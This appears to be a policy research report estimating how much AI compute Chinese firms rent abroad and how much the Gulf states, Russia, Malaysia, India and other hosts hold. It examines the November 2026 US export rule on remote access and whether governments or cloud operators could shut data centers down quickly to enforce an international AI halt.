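Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would say, so Zakaria ran a simulation. It assigned a range to each known Chinese project abroad and added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers, based on tender documents and news reports. It then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The median estimate was about a million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

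The deals with public chip counts, Tencent's and INF Tech's, total about 43,000 H100e, or 4% of the median estimate. Most of the estimate therefore depends on the multiplier and on guesses about the size of other sites, especially the Johor cluster that ByteDance shares with Oracle.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of about 9 million. The lower bound comes from reported rentals. For the upper bound, King started with the world total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left about 16 million, and subtracting the compute that American frontier labs use left about 11 million. A closer look at the smaller buyers reduced that to about 9 million.

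Nine million H100e is all the compute that was available to rent, so Chinese firms could have been using that much only if cloud companies had almost no other customers. If 18% of the world's compute was outside the United States and China, those other countries had about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. Chinese firms would also have had to rent all of that, plus more than 5 million H100e inside the United States.

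Renting 9 million H100e for a year would also be very expensive. The Business Times quotes a rental price of $7.19 an hour for one Nvidia B300 in late November 2026. At that price, the total would be around $227 billion if a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, like a B200. Long contracts are usually cheaper, but even a third of that sum would be hard to hide in Chinese companies' accounts. Renting Zakaria's median amount would cost about $26 billion, which a few very large companies could pay.

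King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000, if the reports are accurate. That would mean journalists had found nearly all the large rentals, which seems optimistic because the operators have good reason not to disclose them. But reported capacity may also include unfinished sites. Zakaria's median is about 50% above King's lower bound, a reasonable allowance for rentals that reporters missed. So the two analysts disagree much less than the gap between 670,000 and 9 million suggests.

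Neither estimate covers late 2026. If rentals have grown as fast as the world's stock of compute, Chinese firms are now renting about 2.5 million H100e, but there is no direct evidence of that growth.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November and said the rule would keep companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

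The rule affects rentals indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain customers. This applies to customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, which includes a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba.

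"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). BIS introduced this measure in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and it multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It performs half as many 16-bit operations, which gives the same result. The threshold in H100s is therefore

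$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 760$$

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) uses almost the same conversion in describing an earlier American rule, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s.

This threshold is low compared with INF Tech's rental, which is more than seven times as large, and Tencent's, which is about fifty times as large. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold covers almost any AI data center.

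The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as a unified whole. An operator with 500 H100s for Chinese customers at each of two linked sites would exceed it. The rule also covers later changes of use. If a Thai company bought chips to serve local banks and then gave a Chinese developer access to them, it could need a license even though the purchase broke no rule. Building American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content doesn't apply.

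Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Losing access to Nvidia's next chips is a serious threat to an operator that plans to keep expanding, but it matters less to one that already has all the chips it wants.

A second part of the rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule describes these countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this part if the exporters file monthly reports. Oracle could therefore keep sending chips to its own sites in Malaysia, but would still need a license under the first part if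 those sites gave ByteDance more than the threshold.

Another exemption covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This could matter a great deal for ByteDance, whose main business is recommending videos. A chip that ranks videos can also run a language model, so someone would have to check how ByteDance used its chips after they were installed.

The other measures affect the rental market less directly. BIS has restored older license requirements for three groups of countries that raise security or proliferation concerns, tightened checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers, and formally repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. It can also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports or blacklisting companies.

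### Doubts about enforcement

It is unclear whether American export law covers rented compute. The government has not treated cloud computing power as an export for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also says in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the controls don't clearly cover renting. The House has passed a bill to settle the question, but it needs the Senate's approval. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers also want to put several export control measures in the annual defense bill.

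BIS partly avoids this problem by controlling chips, which are plainly exports. Tan argues that BIS already had the power to attach conditions to chip exports but had chosen not to use it. But Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are contestable, so a data center that had signed a long contract in good faith might challenge them.

Chips that stay in the United States are not exports either, so the rule appears not to cover rentals there. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones. That would be a gap in the export control, but it would make a halt easier to enforce, because American officials can reach a data center in Texas much more easily than one in Johor.

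Enforcement also depends on someone knowing who the customer is. Tan describes how customers can hide behind anonymous shell companies, disguise their location with virtual private networks, and split their work among several clusters. Cloud companies would have to do most of the checking, since BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on physical chips. A license is required only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the Chinese customer, which a well-made shell company can prevent.

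Splitting the work among providers would be a bigger problem for a ban on running models than for a ban on training them. A Chinese firm could rent 700 H100s from each of 50 unconnected providers and have 35,000 in all. If none of the providers had other Chinese customers, each would stay below the threshold. The firm would struggle to train one large model across so many separate sites, but it could run copies of a finished model at all of them without much trouble.

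The critics of cloud controls that Tan discusses also worry that China would retaliate. It makes 93% of the world's magnets, and it restricted exports of rare earths after the United States expanded its controls in 2025. Data centers in Southeast Asia might turn to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, although Chinese companies don't have many to export yet. American intelligence agencies can legally collect information on foreign customers from American cloud companies, and they would lose this source of information on Chinese developers if the controls cut those developers off.

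Still, the market has begun to react. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that data centers in Asia are looking for American tenants. B300 rental prices fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November. This is weak evidence, since prices move for many reasons and the 90 days had hardly started, but it is what one would expect if owners thought their Chinese tenants would have to leave.

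### What Chinese developers would lose

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company expects that interval to stretch to a year or longer if it loses all its foreign compute. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had hoped to release a model with about three trillion parameters by the end of 2026, but one of these people said the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

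These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and other things were also slowing the companies. Z.ai's model was already late, partly because American developers had got better at preventing distillation. Z.ai has since released a model based on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. A developer that loses chips can make up for some of the loss with better methods.

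Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, so the distance from China doesn't seem to have stopped them. Zakaria doubts that Chinese firms can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. The delay would be a problem if a firm combined chips in Johor with chips in Shanghai, but a run that stays inside one foreign site only has to exchange instructions and results with China from time to time.

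If Moonshot's forecast is right, cutting off rentals would slow China's progress without stopping it, which would be useful for a halt of a few months. A cutoff would also weaken Bessent's argument against an American pause, since Chinese developers would catch up more slowly using only chips located in China.

### Whether renting helps or hinders a halt

A coalition could cut off access to many of the rented chips through their owners. Washington could order Oracle to close ByteDance's account in Johor, and Japan, an American ally, would probably tell Tencent's provider to close Tencent's. Indonesian and Malaysian owners would be harder to compel, though Malaysia has advised its data centers to stop serving seven companies on American blacklists, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

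Hidden tenants are mainly a problem for a selective halt, since an owner can shut down a whole cluster without knowing who is using it. The new rule might help identify these tenants, because data centers that apply for licenses will have to tell BIS about their Chinese tenants. It won't identify tenants of data centers that don't apply.

If an emergency order made a foreign cloud company close a Chinese developer's account, the developer could still run its models on chips in China, provided it had kept copies there. It would have less compute and might lose some work.

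Using this leverage now also conflicts with keeping it for an emergency. Tan reports the argument that the United States can cut off China's cloud access only once. If Chinese firms have already left their foreign data centers when a dangerous model appears, the coalition can't threaten to evict them, but it also won't need to, because the compute they gave up will no longer be running their models. An early cutoff therefore harms a halt mainly if Chinese firms replace the lost compute with chips that the coalition can't reach.

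Chinese firms that lose access to compute rented abroad probably can't replace much of it in the short run. The rented chips will stay where they are and go to other customers. Huawei's output already limits how quickly Chinese developers can build large sites, so extra demand won't immediately produce many more chips. Smuggling is the likelier substitute. Bloomberg reported in November that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At eight chips per server, that is 256 chips. Smugglers would have to deliver about 400,000 B300s to replace all the compute in Zakaria's median estimate.

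The risk is greater over several years, because money that Chinese firms now pay to foreign compute providers could go to Chinese chipmakers instead. The resulting chips would be in China and Chinese-owned, with no American supplier. The rule probably reduces the compute that Chinese developers could keep using during a halt in the next year or two, but it might increase the compute available to them during a later halt.

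BIS could keep more leverage by approving large rentals instead of refusing them, on condition that the owner names the real user and can close the account within hours. That would suit an emergency halt better than an outright ban, but it would also let Chinese developers keep training on some of the best American chips, which the rule's supporters want to prevent.

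## State-backed AI compute in the Gulf and Russia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia plan data centers that could hold more than 20 million H100e, but very little of that capacity was running in late 2026. The chips are mostly American, and American companies will run or rent many of them, so a coalition would have more ways to stop their use than it has in China. Russia has far fewer chips, but the coalition has almost no control over them.

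### What is running and what is only planned

The best-documented site is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it for OpenAI and probably owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry updated on 23 November 2026, lists no compute running there. Epoch AI expected the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of IT power and 253,000 H100e, to open at the start of December.

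That forecast is based on old evidence. Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site, from November 2025, shows both buildings partly finished. A similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, looked three to six months further along at the time, though work there was moving more slowly. The Ajman site is more than a year late and is now also due in December.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Stargate UAE will reach its full size, one gigawatt and about 2 million H100e, in January 2028. The 2025 image showed no clear sign that work had begun on the remaining buildings. If chip sales grow as fast in 2027 as they did in 2026, the world will have bought about 135 million H100e by January 2028, and the finished cluster would hold about 1.5% of that total.

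Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The other four are still only planned, and power could be an obstacle because the full campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE and licenses to ship 60,400 more. An A100 counts as about 0.32 H100e, so the total would be about 26,000 H100e if all the licensed chips have arrived. That is about 0.1% of the 23 million H100e that Voronoi (2025) attributed to the country.

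Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its AMD MI355X chips were serving customers by September, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026), but it isn't clear how many there are.

Humain's firmer plans are much smaller than its headline ones. In November 2025 it said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The plan it announced with Nvidia in October 2026 covers about 27,000 chips, less than 5% of that number. The plan is for up to 84 megawatts, 50 of which are for an unnamed American customer (The National, 2026, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*).

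Funding is another reason to discount the larger figures. Humain plans more than six gigawatts and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In November it signed financing deals worth $667 million (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). Six gigawatts would cost about $227 billion at Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt for Stargate UAE.

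Qatar has permission to import up to 300,000 AI chips through 2028, including 200,000 for data centers that American companies run, according to *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a blog post by the technology company iFynx. These figures don't show how many chips Qatar has, because they only cover permitted imports.

| Program | Running in late 2026 | Planned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | None as of 23 November | 200 MW in December 2026, 1 GW by early 2028 | Epoch AI |
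| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Some chips, number unclear | Up to 250 MW more from 2027, 1 GW in total by 2030 | Evertiq |
| Humain with Nvidia | No figure | About 27,000 chips, with large deployments from mid-2027 | Hancock |
| Humain with xAI | No figure | 500 MW | Hancock |
| Qatar | No figure | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | iFynx |

American export approvals give a rough idea of how much compute the Gulf had before Stargate UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, apparently per company. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that makes 175,000 H100e for the two companies together. Microsoft's chips bring the total to about 200,000 H100e, or 0.4% of the compute bought worldwide. This total leaves out Amazon and other companies, but it may include chips that haven't been installed yet.

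### Who could stop each site

If Washington ordered it, an American company could shut down its own sites in the Gulf without the host government's help. This applies to Microsoft's chips in the UAE and to Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. Amazon also planned to launch a cloud project in Saudi Arabia this year (Combs 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*).

OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, so if the US ordered a halt, they could quickly stop OpenAI's models and lock the machines from abroad. But G42 would still have the building and the chips. Its engineers could probably wipe the servers and install a freely available model, though getting such a large cluster working without the operators' help might take weeks.

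A coalition also couldn't expect much help from G42 against the Emirati government. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls the company, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If the government agreed to a halt, it could cut the site's power and tell G42 to leave the machines off.

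Similarly, if an American tenant withdrew its work from Humain, the Saudi state-owned company would keep the hardware and could give it to someone else.

Withholding spare parts would work slowly, because an operator can take parts from some servers to repair others. Losing software updates wouldn't stop a model that is already running. These threats might help end a refusal that had lasted a year, but they would do little in the first two weeks.

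### What the licenses require

Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the November 2025 approvals as part of "Compute Diplomacy". The Commerce Department said the approvals depended on security and reporting requirements, but the detailed terms don't seem to be public.

On 10 July 2026, BIS introduced a list of approved users in the UAE who can receive advanced chips without a license (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The list includes Emirati government agencies, among them the armed forces; G42 and its subsidiary Core42; and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The recipient and every end user must be on the list. State-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify automatically.

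The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep them, the two companies must become American by then or apply again. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. The deadline may explain why G42 would consider such a sale.

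The rule governs who may receive chips and doesn't require anyone to switch them off at Washington's request, so the main penalty for ignoring a halt would be losing future shipments. BIS has an officer in the UAE who helps monitor trade in sensitive goods to catch diversion, but this gives BIS no control over what the chips run.

*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, recommends that the United States adopt a framework for AI infrastructure abroad instead of making separate deals. A duty to stop specified systems on request would fit well in that framework. Washington could probably secure this duty most easily now, before most of the chips are delivered.

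### What the war with Iran changed

After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon's cloud services in the region had still not returned to normal. These attacks support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that physical attacks can disable data centers, although these sites had no special protection.

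In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

Reuters' sources said the UAE would now probably spread the rest of the campus across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, air defenses, and backup power and cooling. The most sensitive facilities, such as those with military data, might go inside mountains. Reuters couldn't establish how close the government was to a final plan, and G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

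If the UAE spreads its compute across many underground sites with backup power, a halt will be harder to enforce against its wishes. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, and satellite images would show less of each one, although the chips would still have to release heat, which might be detectable. Backup power would let a site keep running for a while after someone cut its grid connection.

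The war seems to have changed the design of these projects more than the decision to build them. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that work on the Abu Dhabi campus continued after measures to protect workers, and that Humain says it is on schedule. Epoch AI predicted in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute. The companies have an interest in sounding confident, so there may still be delays.

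### Would the Gulf states join a halt?

The UAE has strong reasons to cooperate with a halt. Almost 90% of the compute planned for Stargate UAE will still be undelivered after the first two buildings open, so refusing would put most of the project at risk. The country also needs protection from Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) links the July rule to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran.

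Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds chip race* (2026) reports that in November the UAE and Qatar signed a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The declaration proposes working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and supply-chain cooperation. Signing it shows that the two governments want to align with the US, but it does not commit them to shutting down data centers.

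The money already spent is a fairly weak reason for the UAE to refuse a short halt. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion, or about $125 million a month over five years. Lost rent would be higher, at roughly $520 million a month based on November's rental price for a B300. The UAE could easily afford a month of that, and the coalition could offer to pay. But a halt of several years would take up most of the chips' useful life.

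The Emirati government might care more about losing the AI service than about losing the rent. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. Once ministries depend on those models, a halt would interrupt their work, and officials would probably ask for exceptions.

A halt would also tempt the Gulf states to take business from the United States. Essaid (2026) reports in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty over American policy could give the region's technology companies an advantage. If American data centers had to close, developers would have a much stronger reason to look for compute in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. But many of those developers are American, and the same order would also apply to them abroad.

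China could encourage a refusal to join the halt by offering chips, investment or oil contracts. The UAE would find such an offer hard to accept because it agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, and China would struggle to supply the chips because Huawei has few to spare. The offer may become more attractive in a few years.

The UAE would probably join a halt of a few weeks aimed at particular systems, especially if OpenAI's models were among them. Saudi Arabia probably would too, though the July rule doesn't cover it and its formal AI ties to Washington are looser. Both would be much less reliable in a long halt, particularly if China were still building.

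### Russia

There seems to be no reliable public count of Russia's AI chips, and the best-known machines are old. In 2021 the internet company Yandex had three supercomputers in the Top500 ranking, with about 3,800 Nvidia A100s between them, and the state-controlled bank Sber had one with about 800. The four machines together come to roughly 1,450 H100e. In 2023 Moscow State University opened a machine that it rated at 400 petaflops for AI, equal to about 400 H100s if the rating is for 16-bit arithmetic.

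Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, but chips kept arriving through other countries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. That is roughly $270,000 per server, about the price of a machine with eight H100s. If all the servers were like that, they added almost 9,000 H100e, several times as much as the older machines combined.

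These sources add up to about 11,000 H100e, or 0.02% of what the world has bought. The true figure could be many times higher, since a single trade route brought in more compute than the known supercomputers hold. Even 100,000 H100e would be 0.2% of the world total and about 3% of China's.

At the start of 2025, Russian President Vladimir Putin told his government and Sber to develop cooperation with China on AI, and Sber then said it planned joint research with Chinese scientists. Neither step included a commitment to supply chips. WireScreen found Chinese resellers offering banned Nvidia chips to Russian buyers, and these resellers may be more useful to Russia than any official plan.

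Russia is therefore a poor place to train a frontier model, but a banned model that already exists could be run there. Even 11,000 H100e would be enough to serve many users, and someone with a copy of the model's files could bring them to Russia on a few disks. They would need consent from the owner of the chips and probably from the government. If Moscow agreed, the coalition would have no accounts or legal shipments that it could cut off in response.

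### When sovereign compute is out of reach

Governments use the word "sovereign" for different arrangements. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes activities that belong to a country's companies from activities on its territory, and notes that neither connection alone gives the country's government control. Stargate UAE's chips are on Emirati land and probably belong to an Emirati company, but OpenAI and Oracle could still stop what runs there.

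The operator of an AI system can stop it within minutes, while the chip supplier can mostly just limit what the owner adds later. If Humain's own staff run a cluster of American chips, Washington can restrict the cluster's growth but has little control over its current work. The same distinction applies to India's national program, regardless of how its government describes it.

The July rule could increase or reduce American control over Emirati compute. If G42 became an American company, its chips would come under American law, although the staff on site would still be subject to the government in Abu Dhabi. But the rule also lets Emirati ministries and the armed forces buy chips directly, and their approval has no expiry date. If they installed those chips in a mountain and ran them with their own engineers, the United States would have no company to give orders to.

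A coalition already has little leverage over Russia's AI chips, though many are American and Yandex is a private company. Sanctions have kept the number of chips small, but they have also removed the contracts and licenses that a coalition could have threatened to end. A Gulf state that wanted the same independence on a larger scale would need its own operators, a stock of spare parts and eventually another supplier. It could arrange the operators and spare parts within a few years, but the new supplier would probably have to be Chinese.

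## Malaysia, Indonesia, India and other host countries

In Malaysia and its neighbors, foreign companies own or use much of the AI compute, while governments mostly supply land, electricity and permits. These governments may not be strongly attached to any one data center, but they also may not know which chips are inside. Malaysia's trade minister said as much in parliament on 1 December 2026, two weeks after the United States tightened its rules on chips for the region.

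### How much compute Malaysia has

According to Epoch AI's import data, 18% of the world's AI compute, or about nine million H100e, is outside the United States and China. Trade and rental figures give a rough idea of Malaysia's share.

Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, in the first four months of 2025. According to Notebookcheck, that was 32% more than in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $4.9 billion. At $18,000 to $30,000 per H100e, imports over those 16 months come to between 380,000 and 630,000 H100e. Some of these chips probably went on to China, as the gap in server trade records suggests, but Malaysia has kept importing since then.

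Chinese rentals offer a second way to estimate Malaysia's AI compute. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026. About two thirds of this rental demand is in Southeast Asia. If China has 3 to 3.5 million H100e at home, its companies are renting roughly 600,000 to 700,000 in the region. Garcia Herrero also estimates that more than 45% of Malaysia's data center capacity has Chinese owners or tenants. If all of the region's rented chips were in Malaysia and made up 45% of its AI compute, the country would have about 1.3 to 1.6 million H100e.

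That is probably too high, because some of the rented chips are in Thailand and Indonesia. Malaysia seems most likely to have about one million H100e, or 2% of the world total, but half or twice that would not be surprising.

The official figures for Malaysia's data centers are much larger. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), its 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That would power almost 17 million H100s, nearly twice the AI compute in all countries outside the United States and China. Most of it must therefore be for ordinary servers or for sites that don't exist yet. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may reserve electricity well ahead of demand to lock in the price, with half of it meant for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of the future capacity that companies have signed for in Southeast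 Asia might never materialize.

### Who owns the buildings and who uses them

Most data centers in the region are colocation sites, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling for other companies' machines. Garcia Herrero puts colocation at 84% of capacity in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In the United States, companies such as Google and Microsoft built 48% of live capacity for themselves.

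American private equity firms own four of the ten largest data center operators in Southeast Asia. The two biggest, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the top ten's capacity and have ties to China mainly through ByteDance. Across Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, about 32% of live capacity has a known Chinese owner or tenant. Almost another third has unknown tenants, so the Chinese share could be as high as 63%. These shares cover all data centers, and the Chinese share of AI chips may well be higher.

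### What Malaysia did when Washington asked

In early 2025, American officials worried that Nvidia chips were reaching China through third countries (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia responded that July by requiring permits to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. The permits don't restrict who can use chips that stay in Malaysia.

Malaysia's government is considering a law to monitor data centers and their chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani wants companies planning data centers to disclose the operator, location and number of GPUs. He said on 12 November that he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed unit that reportedly ran chips for Alibaba. He couldn't see which law would apply if the company used the chips in its own data centers.

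After the United States announced its new rule in mid-November, Johari said data center operators should comply (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). But his ministry would notify the 117 projects only once the US government had officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

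On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the rules without knowing who was importing the chips. He asked Washington to "give us a list" (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). *US chip curbs* (Ariffin, 2026) reported the same day that Malaysia was still seeking clarification before putting the controls into effect.

Malaysia acted much faster when it had the names of specific companies. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, three of them in Malaysia. Within about a day, the trade ministry had instructed its investment agency to tell data centers not to host or serve these companies. A halt order that named companies and addresses would probably get a quicker response than one that banned a type of AI system. However, sending a notice about seven companies is much easier than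 closing a data center full of paying customers.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also told parliament on 1 December that he was willing to let Washington require American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he rejected any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His statement was about factories and investment, so it is unclear what he would do about Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips.

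In an interview published the week before, Anwar said that Malaysia leaned toward neither power, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with (The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026)). He also said that foreign investors who wanted the government's help to protect their supply chains would have to pay for it. A coalition that asked Malaysia to shut down data centers might also be told to pay.

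On 6 December, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that negotiations with the United States were continuing and that a common ASEAN position would strengthen Malaysia's case. He had raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister and hoped to discuss it with Indonesia's president, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). If these governments also tried to agree on a common response to a halt, they could bargain harder but would take longer to reply.

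### India's state program and the American sites around it

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. One of its aims is technological sovereignty. By late 2025, Indian developers and researchers could rent about 38,000 AI chips through the program. Private Indian companies such as Yotta own the chips, and the government pays part of the rent.

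If every chip matched an H100, the state program had 38,000 H100e, about 0.2% of the world total at the time. It has probably grown since, but American companies plan to spend far more in India. Google announced a $15 billion data center hub in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and Microsoft announced a $17.5 billion investment in the country two months later. Each sum is at least 12 times the state program's total budget.

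India's program is still large enough to matter if a halt bans training. The government allotted 4,096 H100s to Sarvam, a start-up building Indian language models. Under MIRI's assumptions, training on that many chips would reach the institute's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

The November rule doesn't single out India, and few Indian data centers are likely to have enough Chinese customers to need a license, because India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020. India's response to American chip rules is therefore much weaker evidence than Malaysia's of what the country would do in a halt.

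### Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

Indonesia's best-documented AI cluster, which the Shanghai start-up INF Tech has used, has somewhat under 6,000 H100e. The Chinese-linked share of capacity is over 45% in Malaysia and Thailand but 32% across Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, so the combined share in Indonesia and Singapore must be below 32%. Indonesia's position on the American rules is less clear than Malaysia's.

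Singapore has about 1.4 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds and little land for more. It matters more as the place where companies such as Megaspeed have their headquarters and sign contracts. Its government said in November that it does not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to evade other countries' export controls (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). It has also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help Singapore's investigations, despite repeated requests.

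Garcia Herrero estimates that Thailand's capacity is about as closely linked to China as Malaysia's. Brazil is less connected to the Southeast Asian rental market, but TikTok is planning a large data center in the northeastern state of Ceará.

### Whether anyone could stop a site within hours

All of these governments could probably have a data center's power cut, but it is less certain that they have a law allowing them to do it quickly. None of the powers below was written for an AI halt.

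| Country | Closest existing power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The king can proclaim an emergency. A 2021 pandemic ordinance then let officials take over buildings | A drastic political step |
| Singapore | Under the Cybersecurity Act, a minister can order measures against a serious and imminent threat | The threat must concern cybersecurity |
| India | The Disaster Management Act, which the government used to close most businesses at four hours' notice in 2020 | The 2020 order exempted internet services |
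| Thailand | Under the Cybersecurity Act, officials can seize computers during a serious threat | They generally need a court order |
| Indonesia | The communications ministry can block online services, as it did with PayPal in 2022 | Blocking a service doesn't stop training |
| Brazil | Courts can block online services, as the Supreme Court did with X in 2024 | Same as in Indonesia |

India and Singapore seem best able to act within hours. Malaysia's government could probably persuade the national power company, Tenaga Nasional, to disconnect a site, since state funds are the company's largest shareholders. But the site's owner might challenge that in court, and backup generators could keep the machines running for a day or more.

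As in the Gulf, an American cloud company could shut down its own machines from the United States without the host country's permission. Its customers might sue in a Malaysian court, but the machines would already be off.

An American landlord has less leverage, because it controls the electricity but not the tenant's chips. If Washington ordered it to cut the power, the tenant could ask a local judge to block the shutoff, and the staff on site would have to choose between obeying their employer and obeying the court. This leverage may also disappear, because Garcia Herrero reports that the American private equity firms are all considering selling their data center companies, and the buyers may not be American.

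If Malaysian companies own both the chips and the building, only the Malaysian government can act quickly. It would have to know that the site mattered, but it is currently asking the US government for names.

### What would pull a host each way

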